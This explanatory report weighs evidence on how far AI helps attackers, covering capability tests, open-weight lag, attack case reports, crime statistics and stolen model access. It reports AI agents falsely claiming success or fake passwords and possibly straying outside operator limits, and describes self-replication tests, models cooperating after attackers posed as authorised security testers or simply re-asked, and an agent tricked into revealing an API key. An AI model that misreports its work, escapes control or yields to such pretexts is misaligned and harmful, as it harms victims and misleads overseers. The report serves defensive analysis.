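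Judgements about AI's help with biological attacks are harder to check than those about hacking. Nobody can safely carry out a biological attack as a test, so testers rely on written questions, uplift trials and expert opinion. Even a strong result can leave a lot of doubt. For example, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write feasible instructions for recreating a virus, but writing instructions is only one stage of making a weapon.

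The company also sets the threshold, chooses most of the tests and interprets the results. Because it earns money from selling the model, it has a reason to find that the model falls just below the threshold. But a company might also enjoy the publicity of announcing a dangerously capable model. Outside tests reduce both problems. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before its release, and the Zero Energy results make OpenAI's "Critical" rating more credible than the company's word alone would. These results do not settle whether OpenAI set its threshold at the right level, and thresholds with similar names at other companies may mean something different.

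### Copying itself to another computer

A model that could copy itself to computers outside its developer's control would be hard to switch off. Such self-replication would require the model to obtain its own parameters, find another computer powerful enough to run them, install itself there and keep its access. Researchers test these skills separately in closed environments.

AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 30 systems. Success rates on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer. The institute still thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers.

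An average of 60% across separate skills can hide a weakness like that. Suppose replication takes four skills and a model succeeds at each 60% of the time. If the results are independent, it completes all four 13% of the time. If it instead succeeds at three of them 78% of the time and at the fourth only 6% of the time, the average is still 60%, but it completes all four less than 3% of the time.

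The open internet also presents obstacles that a test environment may leave out. Companies that rent out computers want payment and often proof of identity, and they may close an account with unusual activity. The model's size is another obstacle. The open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At one byte per parameter, a copy would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. A large transfer from a developer's servers might also attract attention.

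Some of these obstacles have weakened. An open-weight model doesn't need to steal its parameters, because anyone can download them. The report also predates Mythos Preview and Astra, which are much better at breaking into computers, and a model could use a stolen computer without paying for it. So the 60% figure and the reassurance that came with it may be out of date. By the time of the report, the institute had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate without a prompt, but that is a separate question from whether they could.

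### How soon open-weight models catch up

Safeguards and limits on access can keep an ability away from attackers only while no freely available model has it. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't monitor users, ban criminals or withdraw the model. Access controls can therefore work for no longer than it takes open-weight models to match the best closed ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models lag behind the best closed models by about four months. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI ran open and closed models on the same tests and matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar results.

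| Open-weight model | Type of test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Single skills | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Single skills | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated networks | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

Open models lag further behind on simulated networks, perhaps because they lose track of a long attack even when they have the skill for each step. But the institute has only a few of these networks and considers them weaker evidence than the single-skill tests. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means open models can handle tasks about a third to a half as long as those the best closed models can handle.

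How far Kimi K3, released in July 2026, lags behind the best closed models depends on the task. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. By then, the strongest closed models were finishing it in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts. The two agencies also asked Kimi K3 to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. It never got as far as running code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

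Safeguards did little to stop the open models in these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after the testers asked again a few times. Cost is not much of an obstacle either. The institute estimated that a full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Few people own hardware that can run such models, but anyone with money can rent it.

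The lag could grow again. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made an unusually large jump, and AISI doesn't claim that open models will repeat it on the same schedule. Developers of leading open-weight models might also stop releasing the parameters. Help Net Security reports that Haigh still expects open models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, they would arrive between January and April of that year.

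That delay is long enough to find and fix many flaws in well-maintained software, especially if defenders can use the best closed models first, but too short to replace most industrial equipment that can't be updated. Haigh advises organisations to install fixes on exposed systems within hours.

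## Reports of attacks by people using AI

Case reports can show that someone used AI in a real attack, but they rarely show whether the attack would have failed without it. In the cases known so far, AI's role ranges from answering a few questions to carrying out most of a break-in.

### Questions before two bombings

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, set off an explosion in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the blast, which caused minor injuries to seven bystanders. Las Vegas police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. In May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus died bombing a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and injured four other people. According to the FBI, he had asked an AI chat program about explosives.

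AI only gave advice in both cases, and both men also had training or help from elsewhere. Livelsberger had military training, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings. Prosecutors charged another man with supplying Bartkus with chemicals, and investigators said the two had experimented together months earlier. The chat records are good evidence that both men consulted AI, but not that it made either of them more capable of carrying out an attack.

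### Malicious code and an unknown flaw

FunkSec, a group that appeared in late 2024, used AI for individual steps of its ransomware attacks, which lock a victim's files until the victim pays. The security company Check Point reported in January 2025 that the group's members seemed inexperienced and that AI had probably written much of their code. The members still had to choose victims, break into their systems and demand ransoms, sometimes as low as $10,000. AI may have helped the group look more dangerous than it was. FunkSec claimed more than 80 victims in December 2024, more than any other ransomware group that month, but Check Point found that some of the data the group published came from older leaks.

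A case from May 2026 involved more capable criminals. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes "prominent" cybercriminals who planned to attack many organisations at once through a zero-day in a popular program for managing computer systems. The flaw let an intruder who already had a valid password skip the second step of a two-step login. There is no known damage, and Google thinks its warning to the program's maker may have prevented the attack.

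Google has "high confidence" that an AI model, though probably not its own Gemini, helped find the flaw and write the program that exploits it. The code had textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These are better evidence that AI wrote the program than that it found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and asked a chatbot to write the program. Google has a plausible but less direct argument that AI helped find the flaw, which was a mistaken assumption about whom to trust. It says language models are good at spotting such mistakes, which conventional scanning tools often miss.

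State hackers use AI for similar work on a larger scale. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive requests to an AI model to analyse known flaws and check whether attacks on them worked. It thinks the group could not practically have done this much work without AI.

Some malicious programs also query an AI model while they run. PromptSpy, a program for spying on Android phones, sends Gemini a description of the screen and receives instructions on where to tap. The security company ESET discovered it, and Google later found that its makers had designed it to accept other goals. Google detected no copies in its app store.

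### Impersonation and fake accounts

Fraudsters use AI to impersonate people their victims trust. National Law Review's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025) summarises an FBI alert about people who have posed as members of Congress, Cabinet members and other senior officials since 2023. The fraudsters used AI to produce voice messages and texts. They chose the targets themselves, often the official's relatives or acquaintances, moved the conversation to an encrypted app, and then asked for things such as personal documents, a bank transfer or a login code. The alert describes a method that several groups may use, and does not show how skilled they were before using AI.

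Attackers also use AI against identity checks, a stage of fraud that used to require an accomplice or a good actor. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), Amazon found a campaign that used live deepfakes (faked video of a person) to get past the checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* (2026) reports that North Korean operatives who apply for remote computing jobs under false identities use AI to invent CVs and prepare for interviews.

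Influence operations, which covertly try to sway public opinion, have become more automated. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that people working for such operations in Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia used AI for research, writing and translation, but that none had gained "breakthrough capabilities". A pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, added real journalists' voices, probably cloned, to altered videos. AI improved the campaign's existing method, as it had already been faking news reports for years.

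By November, Google had found more ambitious systems. One used Gemini and other AI services to create false personas and distribute their posts, mainly about regional politics in Europe and the Middle East. NTN24 reports that it was instructed to use local slang, deliberate typing errors and pictures with the flaws of a phone camera. A commercial contractor was building another to manage more than 100,000 accounts through virtual phones, and planned to offer it to governments and foreign clients.

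The second system matters more, because accounts that pass for real are scarcer than text, but it was still under development. Google's findings establish that professional propagandists now build AI into their work. They do not show whether readers change their minds, and the number of accounts does not measure that either. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the effect of even a long conversation faded within months.

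### Agents that a person directs

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal gave the agent standing instructions and directed the campaign. Claude looked for ways in, collected passwords, helped decide which data to take, studied victims' finances to suggest a ransom, and drafted the threats. Some demands exceeded $500,000, though victims may not have paid. Anthropic called the attacker sophisticated, but said that one person could now do work that once took a team.

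Three months later, Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes with high confidence is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Its members chose the targets and built a system around Claude Code, and they got Claude to cooperate by pretending to do authorised security testing. Claude then searched for flaws, wrote attack code, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

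Outside security researchers doubted this account. Anthropic had published no technical traces that other companies could use to check it, the attackers relied on ordinary hacking tools, and few of the attacks succeeded. Some researchers also doubted that the group got so much more out of Claude than honest users did. Anthropic itself reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, or presented public information as secret.

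The percentage also doesn't show how much the agent decided. If a person gives six instructions in an hour and an agent runs 1,500 commands, the agent has done 99.6% of the work by count, even if the person made every important decision. Several organisations have documented later campaigns that make Anthropic's general description more believable but don't confirm its figure.

In the second quarter of 2026, Google's incident-response unit, Mandiant, investigated a theft of login details that took less than six hours from planning to completion. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attacker, who was probably after money, compromised an organisation's cloud computers and ran a group of AI agents from them. The attacker supplied a prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents scanned for weaknesses, fixed problems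 as they arose and kept changing their internet addresses. They stole thousands of other organisations' login details. The attacker's prior skill is unclear, but ITPro notes that the speed and scale were more typical of a larger group.

The best-measured case is a campaign against PaperCut, a program that schools and companies use to manage printers. Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026) reports findings by GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks on the internet. The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, built a private copy of the vulnerable system to practise on and used hundreds of agents running on a DeepSeek model. Starting from an empty workspace, the attacker reached the first victim in under four hours, and later broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds at the campaign's fastest point.

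The agents took login details from 280 of the 395 organisations and more sensitive system secrets from 147, but gained full administrator control of the network in only 12, or about 3%. Their speed at the first stage did not bring equal success at the later ones, which is what the chain argument would predict if the later stages are harder to automate. GreyNoise doesn't know whether the attacker meant to use the access or sell it.

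Clubic's *Assisté par des centaines d'agents IA* (2026) reports that the human attacker set the goals and limits and decided what to do with each compromised network, and that some networks sat untouched for days because no new order came. The attacker had listed 28 countries for the agents to avoid, but GreyNoise still found victims in several of them, including Russia and China. These break-ins are weak evidence that the agents chose to disobey, because a mistake about a server's location would have had the same result.

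### ARTEX

ARTEX is a free program that lets others reuse this way of working. It divides a break-in among several AI agents, each using whatever outside model the operator connects. A developer called Autumn-27 released it in July 2026, supposedly for authorised security tests, and withdrew it in October after criminals and spies had adopted it, but others had already made copies.

On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an AI-driven framework for penetration testing, since at least August against banks, governments, healthcare and many other sectors. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that some break-ins went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The most popular models were from DeepSeek's cheap Flash family, which showed no obvious safeguards when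 attackers described their work as security testing. In attacks on South Korean financial institutions, attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people. CrowdStrike, a security company, believes with moderate confidence that a Chinese speaker was behind those attacks and wanted money.

In another ARTEX case, Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, for an attack on customers of the software company ConnectWise. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) explains that the attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer systems, and that this is not the number they breached. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attack "enabled access" to that many systems, but the narrower reading is safer. The attack led ConnectWise to take some of its cloud services offline.

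CrowdStrike has given the most detailed account of how people and agents divide the work. From 17 October, a Chinese espionage group that it calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and defence companies. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that recovered records contain orders in Chinese under the label "human instruction". For example, an operator told the agents to obtain administrator passwords or to find computers without CrowdStrike's protection, and the agents worked out the steps. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) reports that the agents tried several routes at once and switched when one failed.

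According to CrowdStrike, a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. CrowdStrike estimates that the group compromised about 140 of its targets, including cases in which the company has only moderate confidence. It confirmed further activity inside the network at nine organisations.

### Agents built to run without a person

In October 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec described an agent designed to carry out up to 100,000 harmful actions without human approval. They captured its instructions with a decoy server that posed as an unprotected AI service. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the agent was meant to take over other people's AI models and use them to plan its attacks. It used no new techniques, but had about 74 tools for finding targets, breaking in, stealing data and secretly using victims' computers to earn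 cryptocurrency.

Symantec did not identify the operator, who would only have to set a goal and let the agent work. Symantec has good evidence of what the agent was built to do. But the decoy did not run the attacker's tools, so Symantec has little evidence of how often the agent succeeded or how much damage it did.

There is evidence that a system called exploit_agent attacked real targets. Google found it on an unprotected server and described it on 16 November in *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. As recently as September, Google had said it had not seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets.

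Press accounts differ on how much of an attack AI has automated. The headline of TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* (2026) suggests that AI ran a whole attack. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* quotes Google as saying that attackers used AI to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop". That covers finding a flaw and using it to get in, but an intrusion has further stages.

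| Stage | Google's evidence |
|---|---|
| Compare a program's code before and after a security fix | The system did this without a person |
| Write an attack on the flaw that the fix reveals | The system did this without a person |
| Launch the attack | The system did this without a person |
| Explore the victim's network and keep access to it | Scripts "capable of facilitating" this were on the server |
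| Steal data | Stolen data was on the server, with no established link to a particular AI-made attack |

Google has shown that the attackers automated finding and exploiting flaws, but not that they automated the whole intrusion. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google still expects fully agentic intrusions to come later, which suggests it does not think it has found one yet.

The flaws were also easier to find than zero-days, because a company's fix shows where the weakness was. Customers who have not installed the fix remain exposed. The operator had to set the system up and apparently chose the targets, which seem to have been mostly French websites in media, entertainment and education. A comment in Russian in the settings file is only weak evidence of who the operator was. Google has not said how many organisations were affected, so outsiders cannot judge the damage.

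### How cases come to light

Investigators found many of these attackers because they were careless or used a monitored service. Anthropic could examine GTG-1002's activity because the group used Claude. Google found exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left open, and the agent that Symantec reported was caught in a trap. A careful group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers might not appear in any of these reports.

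AI-run attacks are also unusually easy to detect for now. NDTV quotes Google as saying that the new systems "trade stealth for velocity", which leaves traces that defenders can recognise. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent fast, clumsy attacks relative to slow, stealthy ones. They may also leave out attacks in which AI did only one step, such as writing an email, because the email may look no different from one a person wrote.

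Growth in the number of cases is hard to interpret for the same reason. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October before the month was over, according to The Vanguard USA. Attackers had adopted ARTEX in the meantime, but analysts had also learned to recognise it. Counts of ARTEX installations are also hard to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that the company Censys found 1,465 computers with an ARTEX control panel open to the internet. About 650 were in two blocks of identically configured machines, so there may be far fewer operators than panels. Some operators may also be doing legitimate tests.

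Records that investigators recover from an attacker's agents can also be exaggerated, and an investigator who took them at face value would count break-ins that never happened. Check Point found that agents in ARTEX still fail and sometimes falsely report success. Amazon captured the activity of ARTEX agents with decoy systems but could not verify what the agents claimed to have done elsewhere, according to IBTimes UK.

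Most of the companies that publish these findings have something to sell. *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, Google's announcement of the November findings, goes straight from the threat to Google's own defence products. CrowdStrike sells protection against the attacks it describes. Anthropic sells the model that GTG-1002 used, so its report was embarrassing but also advertised what Claude can do. These interests don't make the findings false, and the same companies often hold the only evidence. But the interests are a reason to trust specific, checkable details more than words like "first" and "autonomous".

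CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Amazon, the FBI and India's national cyber response team all reported that ARTEX was used in real attacks, which makes this one of the best-supported findings. Their reports are not fully independent, though. For example, the FBI's figure of more than 1,600 exposed control panels came from Censys, according to The Vanguard USA.

### New entrants or faster veterans

Some attackers appear to be newcomers, including FunkSec. Anthropic's August 2025 report also described a criminal in Britain who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and seemed unable to build its harder parts without Claude. The same report described North Korean job applicants who could not write basic code or professional English on their own. These people used AI to gain skills they lacked, or at least to appear to have them, but they have not carried out the most damaging known break-ins.

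The attackers in the largest campaigns with a known attacker seem to have been experienced. Vapor Panda has spied on governments and companies since 2021, and Microsoft already knew of Storm-0940. Google called the criminals with the zero-day "prominent". John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still mostly target known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a much larger scale.

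The FBI warns that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks. This is a judgement about what the tool makes possible, and most of the users investigators have identified so far are not beginners. Beginners may be using it unnoticed, since companies put more effort into tracing spies who break into foreign ministries than into identifying someone who breaks into a small shop.

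It may not yet be possible to tell whether the PaperCut attacker and the six-hour thief were skilled. Investigators usually judge an attacker's skill by the quality of the attack, but AI improves that quality, so a novice with good agents can look like an expert. An arrest or an earlier trail of attacks would be better evidence than the code. The two cases do suggest that one person, or very few people, can now do work that used to need a team. AI has therefore clearly reduced the labour an attack requires, but there is still little evidence that it has let many unskilled people carry out serious attacks.

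## Counts of attacks and losses over time

If AI leads to more attacks by making them easier to carry out, statistics collected over several years should show at least four changes. Each change could also have a cause other than attackers using AI.

| Prediction | Where it should appear | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| More attackers | More separate groups behind the attacks that investigators trace | Investigators trace more attacks, or one group uses several names |
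| More attacks by unskilled people | More crude attempts, and more arrests of beginners | Skilled attackers automate and can afford to waste attempts |
| Faster attacks | Less time between the publication of a software flaw and its first use | More of the known flaws are recent |
| Greater harm | Higher losses to fraud, theft and extortion | Inflation, more people online, or more victims who report |

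Attackers' skill is hard to measure. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* offers some evidence from files that attackers left behind while using AI tools, which show a wide range of ability. But the collection covers only attackers who left such files, and there is no similar collection from before AI to show whether the share of beginners has risen.

### Zero-days

Finding a zero-day has usually taken rare skill, so these flaws are a good place to look for an effect of AI. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023.

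Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, Google's count rose from an average of 8 zero-days a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August alone. That is about 88 in the first eight months of 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025. But a quarter of them came in August, and the other seven months averaged about 9.4. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* quotes Google's warning that software makers' publication schedules and bursts of activity by attackers can easily sway monthly counts of exploited flaws.

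Flaws that already had a fix account for more of the growth than zero-days. The two together rose from 10.5 a month to 18, and subtracting the zero-days leaves a rise from about 2.5 a month to 7. Google raises the possibility that attackers are using AI to find such flaws by analysing the fixes, as exploit_agent did, but the totals do not show how many of the attacks involved AI.

The security company VulnCheck found much slower growth. It recorded 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, only about 10% more than in earlier periods, according to a Russian-language article, *ИИ выявляет в два раза больше уязвимостей в ПО* (2026). That is about 82 a month, compared with Google's 18, so the two organisations must be counting different things. Greig (2026), in *Google*, describes Google's total as flaws that became public and came under attack within the same period. On that definition,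 a flaw published in November and first attacked in February might not count, and faster attacks would raise the total even if attackers used no more flaws than before.

### A rise without new attackers

The zero-day count could have risen without any new attackers. Suppose 12 groups each use 8 zero-days a year, for a total of 96 a year, or 8 a month. If AI helps each group use 11 a year, the total rises to 11 a month.

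The published count could even have risen without more attacks. Suppose attackers use 16 zero-days every month and defenders notice half of them. If better tools let defenders notice 11, the published count again goes from 8 to 11.

Knowing who was behind each attack would help to choose between these explanations. But Google attributed fewer than half of the 2025 zero-days to anyone, according to SecurityWeek's news report *Google*. Among those it could attribute, spyware companies and China were responsible for the most, and both were using zero-days long before current AI. Google also revises its counts as it learns of older cases, so the figures for recent months are the least complete.

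Very few zero-days have a confirmed link to AI. In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit built with AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' mistakes probably interfered with its use.

### More known flaws and faster attacks

The number of published flaws has grown much faster than the number attackers exploit. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) cites Google's count of new flaws, which rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws published during the year.

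VulnCheck attributes most of this growth to software makers getting better at searching their own code. Oracle's July 2026 update fixed 1,449 flaws, compared with 309 a year earlier. But part of the increase predates today's AI tools, since Greig reports that yearly submissions to the main US database of flaws rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025.

Flaws found by AI have not led to a wave of attacks so far. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses Claude to search for flaws, had reported 23,019 potential problems by May 2026. VulnCheck found that 126 of them had official identifiers and that attackers had used one. These counts miss some cases because the records have no standard label for flaws found by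 AI, and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own systems without publishing them.

There is better evidence that attacks have become faster. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%. The speed-up therefore seems to come from attacks on flaws that were already public, and AI that analyses fixes would help attackers exploit those.

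But the large number of new flaws may explain part of the change. When a larger share of known flaws is recent, a larger share of the flaws attackers choose will be recent too, even if nobody works any faster.

Attackers can move much faster than the median. Hacktron, an AI agent built for security research, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group exploit it within four days of publication, and five more groups within seven days. AI helped defenders find the flaw, and that discovery also helped attackers once the flaw was public, but this case doesn't show that the attackers used AI themselves.

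### Exploits that do not work

In August 2026, researchers working with help from AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Its developers rushed out fixes on 21 October after details leaked. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and Australia's cybersecurity agency took websites offline as a precaution.

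Hundreds of programs then appeared online that were said to exploit the flaws but did not work. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) quotes Google's description of them as "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't". Security staff had to check each one because any might have worked. Checking 300 programs at an hour each would take one person seven and a half 40-hour weeks. With AI, each program may have taken its author only a few minutes to produce.

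People with little skill can therefore burden defenders without breaking into anything. The chain of stages leaves out this burden because it counts only the harm from attacks that succeed. Some of the people who wrote these programs may not have been attackers, since people also publish such programs to get attention or to help others test their systems. The number of published exploits is therefore a poor measure of the number of attackers. *8,539 reasons to rethink how vulnerabilities get patched* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the number of new flaws with public exploit code rose 76% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. It would be useful to know how much of that code works.

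Most of the real attempts on PHP failed too. About three weeks after the fixes, millions of attempts had been reported but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. More break-ins may still be discovered. ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update* reports that the security company Sophos announced a break-in, then withdrew the claim on 22 October after finding only scanning and failed attempts. A database that had copied the first announcement would have recorded a break-in that didn't happen.

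### Fraud and ransomware

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center publishes yearly totals of the complaints it receives and the losses victims report.

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 792,000 | $4.2 billion |
| 2021 | 847,000 | $6.9 billion |
| 2022 | 801,000 | $10.3 billion |
| 2023 | 880,000 | $12.5 billion |
| 2024 | 860,000 | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | 1,009,000 | $20.9 billion |

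Losses rose every year, but they rose fastest before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. They grew about 2.5-fold from 2020 to 2022, then doubled over the next three years. AI can't have started this growth, though without it the growth may have slowed more.

Until 2024, the number of complaints changed little while the average loss more than tripled. This suggests larger frauds, such as fake cryptocurrency investments, more than an increase in the number of fraudsters. Complaints rose by 17% in 2025, which better fits the argument about cheap mass attacks. But one year is weak evidence of a trend, and people may also have become more willing to report fraud.

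For 2025, the FBI counted about 22,000 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of about $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Total losses grew by $4.3 billion that year, so even if all the AI-related losses were new, they would account for only about a fifth of the growth.

The true share could be much higher, because the figure depends on what victims noticed. Someone who loses money to a well-written message usually can't tell whether software wrote it. But a victim who has read about cloned voices may suspect AI when the caller was just a good mimic. Companies that publish figures for "AI-enabled" crime face the same problem. Unless they explain how they tested for AI, the label could cover anything from a translated email to an attack that AI agents ran, and even a correct label doesn't measure how much AI helped the attacker.

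Ransomware statistics are even less informative about AI. Analysts often count the victims that gangs list on their websites, and gangs have a reason to exaggerate, as FunkSec apparently did. Rapid7, a security company, counted 881 listed victims in the United States in the second quarter of 2026, but a single quarter can't show a trend. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransom payments fell by about 8% in 2025, to about $820 million, while the number of victims that gangs claimed rose by about half. Neither company's figures show what share of attacks used AI.

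### AI-made abuse imagery and incident databases

Linking AI to harm is easier when the AI's output is itself the illegal material. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to remove it, confirmed 245 reports of AI-made imagery in 2024, up from 51 in 2023. In 2025, it found 3,440 AI-made videos, up from 13 in 2024.

The IWF's analysts judge by eye whether AI made the material. As the imagery becomes more realistic, they are more likely to mistake it for a real photo or video, so the count may be too low. The 245 reports of AI-made imagery were less than 0.1% of the roughly 291,000 reports of abuse imagery that the IWF confirmed in 2024, though a single report can cover one image or thousands.

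Better detection is unlikely to explain such a large growth in videos, and AI could barely make such videos a few years earlier. This is the clearest case of a rise in harm caused by AI. It is weaker evidence of a rise in the number of offenders, since one person with the right software can make thousands of images.

Incident databases cover many kinds of harm but depend heavily on press coverage. The AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public, recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The OECD's separate monitor draws on news articles and uses AI to explain why each event counts as an incident.

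*AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, counts a Google report about attacks in 2025 and 2026 as a single incident. A database like this can therefore grow because companies publish more reports about AI and journalists cover them more. It also can't be used to calculate AI's share of all harm, because it leaves out events that didn't involve AI.

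### Biological, chemical and terrorist attacks

None of these series is designed to count biological, chemical or terrorist attacks, so none shows a rise in them. The Global Terrorism Index recorded 13% fewer deaths from terrorism in 2024 than in 2023. It includes attacks of every kind, most of them with guns and bombs, so even a large change in attackers' use of AI could go unnoticed.

Major biological attacks are too rare for yearly counts to be of much use. In Righetti's model, AI raises the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 98.5% at the lower rate and still about 90% at the higher one, so a decade without one would be weak evidence that AI had not raised the risk this much. Foiled plots and failed attempts are more common and would be more useful to count, but governments may keep many of them secret.

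### The market for stolen access to AI models

Thieves break into companies' cloud accounts and use up their AI allowance, a crime known as LLMjacking. These thefts are indirect evidence that free open-weight models don't meet all of attackers' needs, since attackers would otherwise have little reason to steal access to paid ones. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant handled several LLMjacking cases in 2026. The fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day, and in the worst cases the total reached $1 million before the victims stopped the abuse.

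These sums buy a lot of computing. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt on a simulated network with Claude Opus 4.6 costs $85, so $100,000 would pay for nearly 1,200 attempts.

Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that an attacker found an exposed control panel for an AI agent and got the agent to reveal the key to METR's account with a model provider. The attacker used the key for about three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits.

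Underground shops resell stolen access to AI models for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens. Google saw more buyers and more sellers in 2026, and the average advertised price of an account more than doubled. Demand probably grew faster than supply, since more sellers would normally push the price down, but the accounts may also have come with better models or larger allowances.

Buyers may want these stolen accounts because the best models are expensive and providers can identify and ban customers who attack people. The bill and the suspicion then fall on the account's owner. Some shops also sell jailbroken models, which no longer refuse harmful requests. The trade suggests that price and providers' checks still hinder attackers, and that open-weight models are not yet a full substitute.

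But it doesn't show how many buyers are attackers. Some may only want cheap help with ordinary programming, or live in a country where the provider doesn't sell. Money also isn't an obstacle to every kind of attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that the open-weight model DeepSeek 3.2 handled basic tasks in finding software flaws for less than $0.70.

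Stolen access is less dependable than an attacker's own copy of a model. One network of hijacked computers made millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours before the stolen credentials stopped working.

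## Tests of whether AI systems act outside their instructions

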